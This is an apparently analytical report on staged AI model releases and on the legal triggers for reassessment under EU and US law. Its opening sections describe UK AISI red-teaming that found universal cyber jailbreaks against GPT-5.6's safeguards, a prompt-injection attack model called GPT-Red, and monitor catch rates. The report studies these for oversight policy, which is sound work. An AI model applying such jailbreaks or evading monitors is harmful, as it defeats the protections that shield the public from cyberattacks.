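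This is the clearest use of staging in OpenAI's documents. A release to everyone on 26 June would have come before those tests were finished.

The results from UK AISI were worse. The institute tested the safeguards in several rounds, and OpenAI made repairs in response, but every round turned up universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them. The jailbreaks often took only hours to develop and didn't seem to reduce the model's ability. By the public release, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and fix the jailbreaks that UK AISI had reported, but the institute expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

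The finding concerned universal jailbreaks, the danger OpenAI had put first. The company worries less about a jailbreak that works for a single request, because a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of steps, and an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each would make slow progress. A universal jailbreak removes the need to find a new one at each step. OpenAI said it aimed to make universal jailbreaks take considerable time and effort to find.

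There are good reasons not to treat the finding as decisive. UK AISI could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations, and it saw immediately how the safeguards had classified each attempt. A real attacker would have none of this information and would probably need longer. OpenAI also reviews suspicious accounts and can ban them. In its tests, the models could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target without human help. These arguments may well justify the release, but OpenAI made that judgement itself, without waiting for a round of testing in which UK AISI failed to get past the safeguards.

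Other parts of the card also changed between June and July:

- OpenAI reported that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. It let users retry a blocked request on a less capable model.
- Individuals in its programme for trusted cybersecurity users now had to turn on stronger account security to keep their access to the most capable models. OpenAI was also taking steps to restrict access in high-risk countries.
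- The monitoring system caught 80.6% of the dangerous cybersecurity examples in OpenAI's test, compared with 81.6% in June. The test consists of deliberately difficult cases, so the system should do better in ordinary use.
- In June OpenAI wrote that its models were better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them in real attacks. In July one passage made a narrower claim, that they were better at this than at reliably carrying out complete attacks on well-defended targets without human help. The introduction kept the broader wording.

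The last change matters because OpenAI uses the comparison to justify broad access. If the models help defenders more than attackers, releasing them widely should make software safer. The narrower claim is easier to reconcile with attacks on poorly defended targets, which OpenAI acknowledged GPT-5.6 might make possible at scale.

A public release also brings in people who were unlikely to be among the first 20 partners, such as teenagers. On a test of whether the models avoid gory content, Sol scored 0.708 and Terra and Luna scored about 0.6, compared with 0.800 for GPT-5.5. This weakness would hardly matter for a company using the models to write code, but it becomes relevant once children can use them. OpenAI pointed to extra protections in ChatGPT for users it believes are under 18.

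It is unclear who decided that the preview could end. OpenAI had announced in June that general access would follow "in the coming weeks", without naming any test result that would delay it. The July card's introduction no longer mentions the government, so readers cannot tell whether officials had to agree.

### August: new versions and free users

OpenAI continued to add to the card after the public release. On 3 August it added an evaluation based on GPT-Red, a model it had trained to attack other models. GPT-Red is particularly good at prompt injection, and OpenAI used it to test whether GPT-5.6 would follow hostile instructions from a user or an outside tool. OpenAI dated the addition, so readers can see that it was not part of the published case for release in July.

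The next expansion came on 6 August, four weeks after the public release. OpenAI updated Sol in ChatGPT and gave people on its free and cheapest plans a new default model for everyday conversations. It published another system card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), for these updates the same day.

Codex kept the July versions of Sol and Luna, so two models called GPT-5.6 Sol were in use at once. OpenAI labelled them by month of release in the card. Without those labels, a customer or regulator could easily have assumed that the July results applied to both. A review trigger that depended on a new product name would not have applied to this change.

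### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it held back the most advanced cybersecurity functions. It had already begun to divide access this way with earlier models. Through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, OpenAI verifies customers' identities and then loosens some restrictions for them. With GPT-5.6, verified users can do work such as analysing malware, but OpenAI still monitors them and blocks the most dangerous requests.

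This kind of staging is more precise than withholding a whole model, because most people can use the ordinary functions and defenders can apply for the sensitive ones. But OpenAI approves applicants one at a time, so the group with sensitive access can grow without any single approval being large enough to prompt another assessment of the whole programme. A cap on trusted users would be one way to force such a review, as the quota on Starlink satellites does.

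Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to vetted cyber defenders on 30 September and to paying customers about two weeks later. Google DeepMind's framework leaves it unclear whether the wider release needs a new full assessment. Google produced a 217-page safety report on Argon, but the report can support the wider release only if its tests cover the safeguards that paying customers encounter. The first stage may not have tested those safeguards well, because vetted users are less likely to attack them and Google may have given the defenders looser ones.

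OpenAI continued to publish supplements during the autumn. Its *Deployment safety* page, which lists the company's safety documents, includes October updates for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, a separate card for GPT-6 Cyber, and an addendum on GPT-6.1 Terra attached to the card for GPT-6 Astra. An addendum saves work when two models are closely related, but GPT-6.1 Terra differs from Astra in both generation and size. Astra's results therefore apply to Terra only if OpenAI can show that the two behave alike.

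### Two halted expansions

OpenAI has twice halted an expansion after a review. In July it disclosed that it had withdrawn and later restored an internal model designed for long-running tasks. In September it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds.

The company withdrew the internal model after the expansion had started, so the review limited further harm but could not prevent what had already happened. Long-running models are especially hard to assess beforehand because a short test will miss any fault that appears only after hours of work. Closely monitored internal use may be the best way to discover such a fault, provided the company is willing to withdraw the model.

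OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra at an earlier stage, before the public had the model. This is stronger evidence that OpenAI's reviews can affect a launch, since the company gave up a planned product in a competitive market. The addendum on GPT-6.1 Terra shows that the halt did not apply to the whole generation, which may be appropriate if Terra, the smaller model, does not share Astra's problem.

OpenAI decided on both halts itself. It did not need an outside body's agreement to restore the internal model, as it would have under a stop condition like the FCC's for Starlink.

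### What a first stage can show

OpenAI gave two main reasons for releasing GPT-5.6 in stages. It argued that no test can anticipate every way people will use a model or combine it with other tools. It also wanted to know whether its safeguards would interfere with legitimate work, and planned to use the partners' feedback to reduce unnecessary blocks and delays before the wider release.

A small group of trusted partners can show fairly well whether the model helps with legitimate work, since they will soon notice if it refuses to help them repair their own software. They are much less useful for estimating misuse, because OpenAI chose them partly for being unlikely to misuse the model. Even if the 20 partners were a random sample of customers, they would be too few. If none of them misused the model, the 95% upper bound on the share of customers who would do so would still be about 14%.

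Feedback from partners also tends to favour looser safeguards, because a partner will complain about a blocked request but has little reason to report a dangerous one that got through. Outside testers can correct this imbalance, and they seem to have done so for GPT-5.6, since OpenAI described its approach in July as more conservative.

Critics object that the first stage of a release largely decides the second. Once a company has announced a model and customers are waiting, a delay is embarrassing and expensive, so reviewers are pressed to find fixes that fit the schedule. The GPT-5.6 release is consistent with this, since UK AISI's findings led OpenAI to change its safeguards but the public still received the model within two weeks. However, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview without promising a commercial release, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra despite its plans to release it. Developers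 do face this pressure, but they can resist it, and it is weaker if they have not promised a date.

OpenAI had a different complaint about the GPT-5.6 preview. It did not want government-run access to become the norm, because this keeps the best tools from the public and from people who defend computer systems. It accepted the preview as a short-term step while it worked with the government on a repeatable process for future releases. The concern about delay is fair, particularly if attackers can obtain similar models elsewhere. But a repeatable process would need to specify which findings postpone a wider release. Otherwise the next company whose safeguards fail in every round of testing will also have to decide for itself whether to postpone.

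The table summarises the stages for which OpenAI or Anthropic published detailed documents.

| | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6, public release | GPT-5.6, August update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First users | Members of Project Glasswing, 7 April | ChatGPT and Codex subscribers, 23 April | About 20 partners, 26 June | The public, 9 July |
| First assessment | 244-page card | Card on abilities and safeguards | Preview card, including simulated public use | Updated card of 9 July |
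| Later expansion | No commercial release planned at launch | API access, 24 April | Public release, 9 July | Updated models and new default for free users, 6 August |
| Gap | Not applicable | 1 day | 13 days | 28 days |
| Further published review | Not applicable | Three paragraphs on API safeguards | Outside tests of the safeguards | New card for the August versions |
| What wider access depended on | Anthropic's judgement | OpenAI's judgement that the safeguards were ready | OpenAI's judgement, possibly with government consent | OpenAI's judgement |

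## AI law in the European Union and the United States: when an assessment must be updated

In the staged releases of 2026, developers mostly decided for themselves what to review before expanding access. Laws in the European Union (EU) and some American states now require a further assessment or report after certain changes. Most of these rules apply when a company alters the AI itself, and they are less suited to cases where an unchanged model reaches more people.

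### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 attaches its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems. Some are safety components of products covered by Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices, and others serve sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring or credit scoring. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment showing that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy and human oversight.

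The EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". *Article 3* defines this as a change made after the system goes on sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alter its intended purpose. *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

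The European Commission's *Article 43* requires the new assessment "regardless of whether the modified system is intended to be further distributed", so a company can't avoid the review by leaving the modified system with its existing customer.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. If the company replaces the underlying model and accuracy falls below the documented level, it probably needs a new assessment. It also needs one if it starts selling the software for choosing which employees to dismiss, because the purpose has changed. The rule does not require a new assessment if the company goes from 10 customers to 10,000, because the system and its purpose are the same, even though any bias in the rankings then affects far more people.

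Under the Act, a change to a system that continues to learn after it goes on sale is not a substantial modification if the provider determined the change in advance and recorded it in the technical documentation for the first assessment. The FDA similarly approves changes to medical software in advance, but it reviews the manufacturer's plan, whereas for most Annex III systems the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), biometric systems are currently the only ones on that list that can require an outside assessor. Providers of the other systems on the list can therefore approve their own future changes, though authorities may later examine the documentation.

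A customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties. The original provider must still help, and the 2026 regulation made this duty more specific by requiring it to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing where relevant. This helps because a customer may not know how the original system fails. The original provider can avoid the duty to help by clearly specifying that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) discusses substantial modification along such supply chains, including when a company adds agentic capabilities to a general-purpose system.

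### The new dates and the exemption for older systems

The EU had planned to apply the high-risk rules to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so the Digital Omnibus on AI regulation postponed the rules. The regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the original date.

| High-risk systems | When the rules apply |
|---|---|
| Sensitive purposes (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
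| Products and their safety components (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Systems already on the market before the relevant date, other than those intended for public authorities, are exempt until they undergo "significant changes in their designs". According to the regulation's recitals, the exemption covers a whole type and model, so a company that lawfully sold one unit before that date may sell more afterwards "as long as the design of that high-risk AI system remains unchanged".

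A company could therefore sell its hiring software to one employer in November 2027 and to thousands more from 2028 without a conformity assessment. The FCC's quota for Starlink satellites prevents this kind of growth.

The exemption also gives companies a reason not to improve older systems, because a significant redesign triggers all the duties at once. Some transitional protection is defensible, since companies designed these systems before the standards existed. But an exemption limited to existing customers, or to a stated number of new ones, would have provided that protection without allowing unlimited growth.

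### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. The Act requires providers of the most capable ones, which could cause large-scale harm, to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) explains how providers can do this.

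The code is voluntary, but companies must still meet the duties in the Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that a company may show compliance in another way. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025. Under the code's own objectives, adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", and the Omnibus confirms that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

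Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must write a Model Report justifying its view that the systemic risks are acceptable. The report must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. If a signatory considers a model safe partly because only vetted firms can use it, the report should say so, and giving anyone else access would then trigger a review.

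The code requires an update if the company has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its justification "has been materially undermined". It gives five examples of such grounds:

- One of the conditions in the report has occurred.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or means of acting have changed materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computation per answer.
- People are using the model in materially different ways, or companies have built it into different systems.
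- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New evidence or better testing methods suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.

A company must also update the report if it knows that a material change in capabilities or use is coming. The code therefore covers changed models and new settings, and its last two examples cover cases where only the evidence has changed.

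### Which updates must come first

The deadline depends on the cause of the update.

| Event | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| It deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update | Finish the update and a full risk assessment before releasing the change |
| Something else undermines the justification | Update the report within "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of it |
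| The model is among its most capable on the market | Send an updated report at least every six months, with exceptions |
| The model reaches a trigger point that the company has chosen | Run a lighter evaluation, and a full assessment if the results call for one |

The first row describes the closest the code comes to a binding trigger. The update and the assessment "need to be completed before the change is made available on the market". The company may reuse earlier analysis that is still appropriate, much as the FAA does in a tiered assessment. It may proceed only if it finds the remaining risks acceptable.

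The company makes that finding itself and doesn't need approval from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It must give the AI Office access to an updated assessment within five business days of confirming the update, so it could release a new version on Monday and submit the assessment the following Monday. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can take up to 15 business days longer, provided it sends an interim report with its justification without delay.

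The six-month rule helps catch gradual change, but one of its exceptions weakens it. No regular update is due if the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed since the last report. The exception does not mention the number of users, so a model could gain 100 million users in six months without needing a scheduled update, although such growth might count as a material change in use and require a separate update.

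The code treats scale as relevant to risk, listing the number of users as a possible source of systemic risk and "user access" as one basis for the lighter evaluations. A company chooses the numbers for its trigger points, but it must describe and justify those points in its safety framework.

The code also limits how much testing a company can defer. Evaluators must test a model with the tools and supporting software that the company has planned or considered for it. If the company already intends to add web access, it should test the model with that access before the first release. The report must also outline how the company expects to develop the model over the next six months, so the AI Office can learn of a planned expansion in advance.

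The code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public 13 calendar days after the first stage of its release, which would be too little time for a new round of testing that long. A company on a similar schedule would have to begin testing for the wider release before the first stage, or show that its earlier results still applied.

### Similar and derived models

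A smaller or slightly altered version of an assessed model can face lighter requirements if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. It doesn't qualify if the company foresees a materially different way for it to cause harm, or knows of a difference in tools or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

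Such a model does not need independent outside evaluation. If it qualifies for every identified risk, it also does not need an updated report every six months. The company must still justify the comparison in its Model Report. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped.

The rules for choosing a reference model limit the gradual drift that is possible at nuclear plants. A recent model can serve as a reference only if it has completed the full assessment and the AI Office has received its report. Models released before the chapter's publication in July 2025 can qualify without a full assessment if the company knows enough about them and has no reason to think their risks are unacceptable. This is a weak starting point, but each year fewer new models will be as limited as those of mid-2025.

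METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a hypothetical developer might turn the code into company policy, and it has a separate section on updating model reports. It draws mainly on the code and, to a lesser extent, on California law.

### California's SB 53

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, such as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

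The Act does not define "substantially modified". Each large developer sets and applies its own test for whether a model has changed enough to need a new report, and must explain that test in its published safety framework.

The summary in the California Legislature's *SB 53* refers to an earlier law on training data that also applies after a "substantial modification" but is more definite about what the term means. The earlier law covers updates that materially change what a system does or how well it performs, including through retraining. If SB 53 used the same definition, adding web access would probably count as a substantial modification, because it lets the model do something new.

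Wider access to the same model would not count under either wording. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, excluding access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. If a company's first 50 customers only test the model, the public release is its first deployment and requires a report. If they use it for ordinary work, the company has already deployed it, and opening it to millions more people does not by itself require another report.

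The Act does give the companies' own rules some legal force. A large developer that fails to follow its published framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) notes that the state's Attorney General enforces the penalty. OpenAI's clause on changed deployment conditions could therefore matter in court, even though OpenAI wrote it. But a developer can revise its framework, as long as it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

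California decided against stronger controls. According to ZwillGen, SB 53 leaves out several requirements in an earlier bill, SB 1047, such as annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. The report under SB 53 informs the public about a release, but nobody has to approve it.

### New York and the federal order

California's governor described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York has since enacted the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final version of the act largely follows California's approach and appears to share its focus on new and substantially modified models. If so, an unchanged model that reaches more people will not meet the reporting trigger in either state.

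A federal executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary government review before release, and OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 followed that month. Because participation is voluntary, the order does not oblige a developer to return for another review before widening access. Any promise to do so would have to be part of an agreement with the government.

### An unchanged model goes public and gains web access

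Suppose a large American developer sells a model to 50 vetted firms, some of them in the EU and California. The developer has signed the EU code and completed its first assessments. It now wants to offer the model to the public and connect it to the web, without changing the model's weights.

| Rule | Opening to the public | Adding web access | Who carries out the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Update required, probably before the opening | Update required before release if the change is material | The developer, which reports to the AI Office |
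| EU high-risk rules | No review because of user numbers alone | From December 2027 at the earliest, if the change substantially modifies a high-risk system | Usually the system's provider |
| California's SB 53 | No new report if the 50 firms already count as a deployment | Report due by release if the developer's own criteria treat this as a substantial modification | The developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not yet in force | Not yet in force | Nobody before 2027 |
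| June 2026 order | Voluntary | Voluntary | The federal government, if the developer agrees |

Web access is the easier case under the code, which lists new tools as a possible reason for an update and treats a model with different tools as a different version. If the developer tested web access before the first release, it can reuse those results. It would still have to consider public use, because hostile web pages and inexperienced users may together create risks that neither creates alone.

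The public release is harder to classify because the strict deadline applies to a deliberate change "to a model", and the model has not changed. There is a good argument that the deadline applies anyway. The code lists restricting access to vetted users as a safety measure and treats versions with different safety measures as different versions, so removing the vetting would produce a different version. Signatories also accept that they should interpret the code in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk.

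A developer could argue instead that only the model's use has changed, so it may update the report within a reasonable time after the release. The order of the two steps would then matter. The developer could first add web access for the 50 firms, after a review that assumes vetted users, and open the same version to the public a month later. The public could then have a web-connected model before anyone had assessed the combination of web access and public use. The developer can prevent this by naming public access in its first report as a condition that would undermine its justification, and by promising to finish the update before opening the model to the public.

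A company that has not signed the code must still assess and reduce systemic risks under the Act, but the code's deadlines do not bind it. The high-risk rules could also apply if another company builds the model into a hiring product. That company would then be responsible for the product's conformity assessment, even if the original developer never intended the model for hiring.

### Who can enforce these rules

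The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can request information, demand access to a model and order a recall. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore stop a deployment, but a developer does not need its approval before expanding one. If the developer has misjudged the risk, the public may already be using the model by the time the Commission acts.

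The EU cannot yet enforce its rules on substantial modification, because the high-risk duties do not begin until December 2027. New York's RAISE Act has not taken effect either, so the state's Attorney General cannot enforce it yet. California's Attorney General can already seek penalties, but a developer that widens access to an unchanged model may not have broken any rule.

The Omnibus also lets the AI Office make commitments legally binding when a company offers them during an investigation into a suspected breach of the Act. Such a commitment could set a trigger for further review in an individual case. This power covers many AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. A company might promise not to offer a high-risk system to new groups of customers until it has completed further tests. If it broke a binding promise like this, the AI Office could reopen the case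 and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover.

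## Arguments for and against binding triggers

SpaceX must get the FCC's permission before it launches more satellites, while most of the new AI laws let developers decide whether an expansion needs review. The arguments for and against each approach come largely from research on regulation and accidents. Some of that research is about how agencies revise their own rules, so it applies to expanding systems only by analogy.

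### The operator's stake in the decision

An operator gains from expanding, while much of the harm from a mistake falls on other people. If the operator also decides whether to hold a review, it may be biased towards expanding without one, even if it acts in good faith. Edison and Boeing both concluded that a change needed no further review, for technical reasons that turned out to be weak.

Regulators don't readily reopen their own decisions either. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) examined 32 American initiatives and found only five that combined an advance commitment to reconsider a policy with gathering new evidence for that purpose. Six others included a commitment to a review every two, three or five years, but the researchers could not confirm that any agency had carried one out.

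In all five successful programmes, the people who assess the evidence work separately from those who decide whether to change the policy. In air safety, for example, critics accused the manufacturer, the FAA and the White House of resisting the NTSB's recommendations after cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10 airliners. Congress responded with a 1975 law that made the NTSB independent.

A legal duty to hold a review may not ensure that it happens on time. Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency to review its air quality standards every five years, but the agency fell behind schedule and began several reviews only after opponents sued and courts ordered it to. This supports letting someone other than the operator enforce a trigger.

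### Small steps that come to seem normal

Gradual expansion can also make people lose sight of how far they have moved from the original assessment. In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how this happened before NASA lost the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Hot gas had been eroding the O-rings, rubber seals in the shuttles' boosters, for years before Challenger was lost, and foam had been breaking off the fuel tanks long before a piece fatally damaged Columbia.

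Engineers noticed both problems, but after a flight with damage, the next often had less, which suggested that they had fixed the fault. Unusual damage seemed unlikely to recur, and frequent damage came to look like normal operation. Vaughan calls this the "normalization of deviance". According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the booster manufacturer's engineers advised against launching Challenger below 53 °F. Managers overruled them, and NASA launched at 36 °F.

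A binding trigger could interrupt this process by forcing a review before the next step. But NASA already required a review before every launch, with four levels and open, adversarial discussion, and the reviewers still approved flight after flight. Senior reviewers depended on the project teams for information. NASA's internal safety staff depended on the agency for money and could not run their own tests. An outside panel was independent but inspected too rarely.

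Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, adds that what she had taken for rule-breaking before the Challenger accident was consistent with NASA's rules. She concluded that the cause was a mistake, not misconduct. If she is right, harsher penalties for disobedience would have made little difference. A trigger would have helped only if it had led to a different kind of review, in which people with their own evidence compared the shuttle with its original design requirements and not just with its last few flights.

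### Reversing an expansion and checking it from outside

Postponing an expansion is usually easier than reversing one. Delaying a launch disappoints customers, but withdrawing a service may disrupt hospitals or businesses that have come to rely on it. The NRC's rules on defects reflected this difference by being more lenient towards a plant already running than towards one that had shut down. Reviewers who assess a system after it has expanded therefore face a stronger case for leaving things as they are.

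A stated event is also easier for outsiders to check than a private judgement. Anyone can see that a company has opened a model to the public, but few people can tell whether its managers had good reason to think the old assessment still applied. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, argues that clearer conditions would make AI developers' policies easier to verify. He suggests that developers make a safety case before further development, before internal deployment and before external deployment. They would commit not to scale or deploy a system further until its safety case succeeds, and if they later used the system outside its original setting, they would have to show that the safety case still held. Outsiders could check these events more easily than a "significant" gain in capability, but the trigger would be binding only if someone other than the developer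 could enforce it.

A fixed review can also encourage research that would not otherwise happen. McCray and colleagues give the example of particulate matter, or fine particles in the air. Congress added money for research, and a ten-year programme produced evidence specifically for the EPA's upcoming reviews. The agency's standards moved from all suspended particles to those under 10 micrometres, and later to those under 2.5, as studies showed the smaller particles did more harm.

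### Changes that nobody listed

Opponents of fixed triggers point out that nobody can list every important change in advance. Schrepel (2026) gives the EU's AI Act as an example in *Adaptive Regulation*. The first draft, from April 2021, classified AI systems mainly by purpose, such as education or law enforcement. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and its underlying model could write a poem or suggest a medical diagnosis, so lawmakers had to add a chapter on general-purpose models, with duties that depended partly on the computation used to train them. They could do this fairly easily only because the Act had not yet passed.

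The same could happen to a list of triggers for an AI product. A list written before models could browse the web might cover new users and new training but omit web access. Pistillo considers the related objection that a standard list of early warning signs of dangerous capabilities would soon be out of date, because international standards usually take about three years to develop. He replies that developers could start with the signs experts agree on and add others later.

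Another reply is to combine a list of specific triggers with a general duty to review any change that undermines the original assessment. The general duty covers changes that nobody foresaw, but it again relies on the operator to judge which changes qualify. A quota would not require that judgement, though it would detect only growth in numbers.

If regulators revise the list of triggers too freely, companies can't plan. Schrepel warns that rules that change without constraint threaten legal certainty and could allow arbitrary enforcement. But he favours defined indicators for deciding when to revise a law, and found that only two of eight recent EU digital laws had a full set of these indicators. Regulators could apply the same principle to triggers by changing them only after notice and for stated reasons.

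### The time a review takes

The US Department of Energy's *Independent Review of Safety Basis Development Processes at Defense Nuclear Facilities* (2023) measured review times for 131 submissions from six sites, including five submissions that were still awaiting a decision. Contractors at these facilities screen changes with a test similar to the NRC's and submit those that need approval to the department's local offices.

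| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Approved within four months | 88 of 131 (67%) |
| Median time | 68 days |
| Mean time | 143 days |
| Submissions that took more than a year | 10 |
| Longest time | 1,327 days |
| Mean without those ten | 92 days |

A typical review was therefore fairly quick, but an operator could not count on a quick decision. One laboratory waited more than three years for a decision on a new capability. The review found no link between the quality of a submission and the time it took. Approval times depended mainly on how urgently the project needed a decision. Most offices were also short of staff, and a new nuclear safety specialist needs about 18 months to qualify.

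The figures leave out major modifications and entirely new safety analyses, which usually take more work, so they probably understate the delay for a large expansion. However, the Department of Energy found that every submission it examined was approved in time for the work that depended on it, so long reviews do not necessarily delay projects if operators apply early.

AI developers work on a much shorter schedule. A 68-day wait would have been about five times the gap between GPT-5.6's limited preview and its public release. Delay can also cause harm if the expansion includes a safety improvement, such as retrained diagnostic software.

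Regulators can reduce this cost by approving some changes in advance, as the FDA does, or by letting an operator make urgent repairs and review them afterwards. The exemption would have to be narrow, because a company can describe almost any new version as an improvement. The Department of Energy also found that small, distinct changes are easier to review promptly. This is useful to operators, but it could encourage the splitting that critics of the Starship reviews complained about.

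### Staying just below the threshold

A fixed threshold also gives operators a reason to stay below it. Suppose a regulator requires another review when an AI assistant reaches 100,000 accounts. The operator could sell one account to each of 1,000 businesses with 500 employees and reach 500,000 people without triggering a review. Even an operator that didn't want to avoid review might choose this design because it would be quicker to launch.

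Morgan (2018) recommends using "red teams" to look for ways to game a regulation before it takes effect. In this example, a red team might suggest counting people instead of accounts, or adding a second trigger for sales through other businesses. Each change closes one loophole but makes the rule harder to apply. A vaguer threshold would be harder to evade, but also harder for outsiders to check.

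### How errors affect the choice of threshold

Any trigger will miss some dangerous expansions and send some harmless ones for review. Suppose that 5 of 100 planned expansions are dangerous. A trigger that catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 20% of the other 95 produces these results:

| | Trigger met | Trigger not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Harmless | 19 | 76 | 95 |
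| Total | 23 | 77 | 100 |

Only 4 of the 23 reviews, or 17%, concern a dangerous expansion, so an operator could fairly complain that most reviews find nothing. At the Department of Energy's mean of 143 days, the 19 needless reviews would add up to more than seven years of waiting, spread across 19 projects. But a low success rate doesn't show that the trigger is set badly, because that depends on how the burden of a review compares with the harm it prevents.

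Let c be the cost of one review, including the delay, and H the harm from one dangerous expansion. Assume for now that a review always recognises danger and prevents the harm. Without any trigger, all five dangerous expansions go ahead, and the total cost is 5H. With this trigger, there are 23 reviews and one dangerous expansion gets through, so the total cost is 23c + H. The trigger is worthwhile if 23c is less than 4H, or H is more than 5.75 times c.

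The regulator could also choose a higher threshold, which would prompt fewer reviews. Suppose this threshold catches 3 of the dangerous expansions and wrongly flags 5 harmless ones. The next table gives each policy's total cost, with the cost of one review as the unit.

| Policy | Reviews | Dangerous expansions missed | Total cost if H = 10 | If H = 50 | If H = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviews | 0 | 5 | 50 | 250 | 500 |
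| Higher threshold | 8 | 2 | 28 | 108 | 208 |
| Original threshold | 23 | 1 | 33 | 73 | 123 |
| Review everything | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Moving from the higher threshold to the original one adds 15 reviews and catches one more dangerous expansion, so it is worthwhile only if the harm from missing one (H) is more than 15 times the cost of a review (c). Reviewing every expansion adds another 77 reviews and catches the last dangerous one, so it is worthwhile only if H is more than 77c. The higher threshold therefore has the lowest total cost when H is 10c, the original threshold when H is 50c, and reviewing every expansion when H is 100c.

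These figures overstate the case for review if reviewers make mistakes. If reviewers recognised only half of the dangerous expansions they examined, the harm would have to be twice as large to justify the same number of reviews. NASA's experience makes it unwise to assume that reviewers will recognise every danger they examine.

The best policy also depends on whether the harm can be undone. Suppose a dangerous expansion would eventually cause harm equal to the cost of 100 reviews, but the operator would notice the problem and withdraw the system in time to prevent or repair 90% of it. Missing that expansion would then cause harm equal to the cost of only 10 reviews, and the higher threshold would have the lowest total cost. If withdrawal would come too late to help, the harm would equal the cost of all 100 reviews, and the regulator should review every expansion. This is an argument for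 stricter triggers on the release of a model's weights, which a company cannot take back, than on a feature it can switch off.

Averages are a poor guide if a single failure would be catastrophic. The trigger in the example misses one dangerous expansion on average, but it could miss more. If it has an independent 80% chance of catching each of the five, it has a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance of catching them all. A regulator that could not tolerate one failure would have to review more expansions or limit what each one could do. It would also have to guess the rates used in the example, since it would rarely know beforehand how many planned expansions were dangerous.

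### Approvals that expire

An approval can be set to expire on a fixed date, after which the operator needs a new one. Morgan discusses such "sunset" rules alongside mandatory periodic reviews. With an expiry date, no one has to foresee which change will matter, and slow drift is reviewed even if it never meets another trigger. A 2006 report by the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, similarly proposed reviewing all available knowledge about a new drug after five years on the market. The office that had approved the drug would have shared authority over later decisions with a strengthened safety office.

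A weakness of approvals that expire is that renewal can become a formality. By the time an approval expires, many people may depend on the system, and an understaffed regulator may renew it with little examination. The operator could also expand a great deal before then, since a two-year approval may allow rapid growth in its first month.

Supporters can answer that an expiry date at least makes the operator suffer from delay, which gives it good reason to submit its evidence early. By contrast, when the EPA reviewed an air quality standard late, the old standard stayed in force. The regulator could make the threat of expiry credible by letting existing users keep the system after the deadline but barring new users, much as the FCC's stop condition halts new satellites without switching off those in orbit.

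### Published reasons for not reviewing

A lighter alternative is to let the operator decline a review if it publishes its reasons. The Administrative Procedure Act has placed a similar duty on American regulators since 1946. As McCray and colleagues explain, interested groups can ask an agency to amend a rule, and the agency must give reasons if it refuses to consider the request. In 2002, the White House budget office reported that the public had nominated 71 rules for reconsideration, 23 of which the responsible agencies had to defend in writing. By 2004 the office seemed to have abandoned the exercise.

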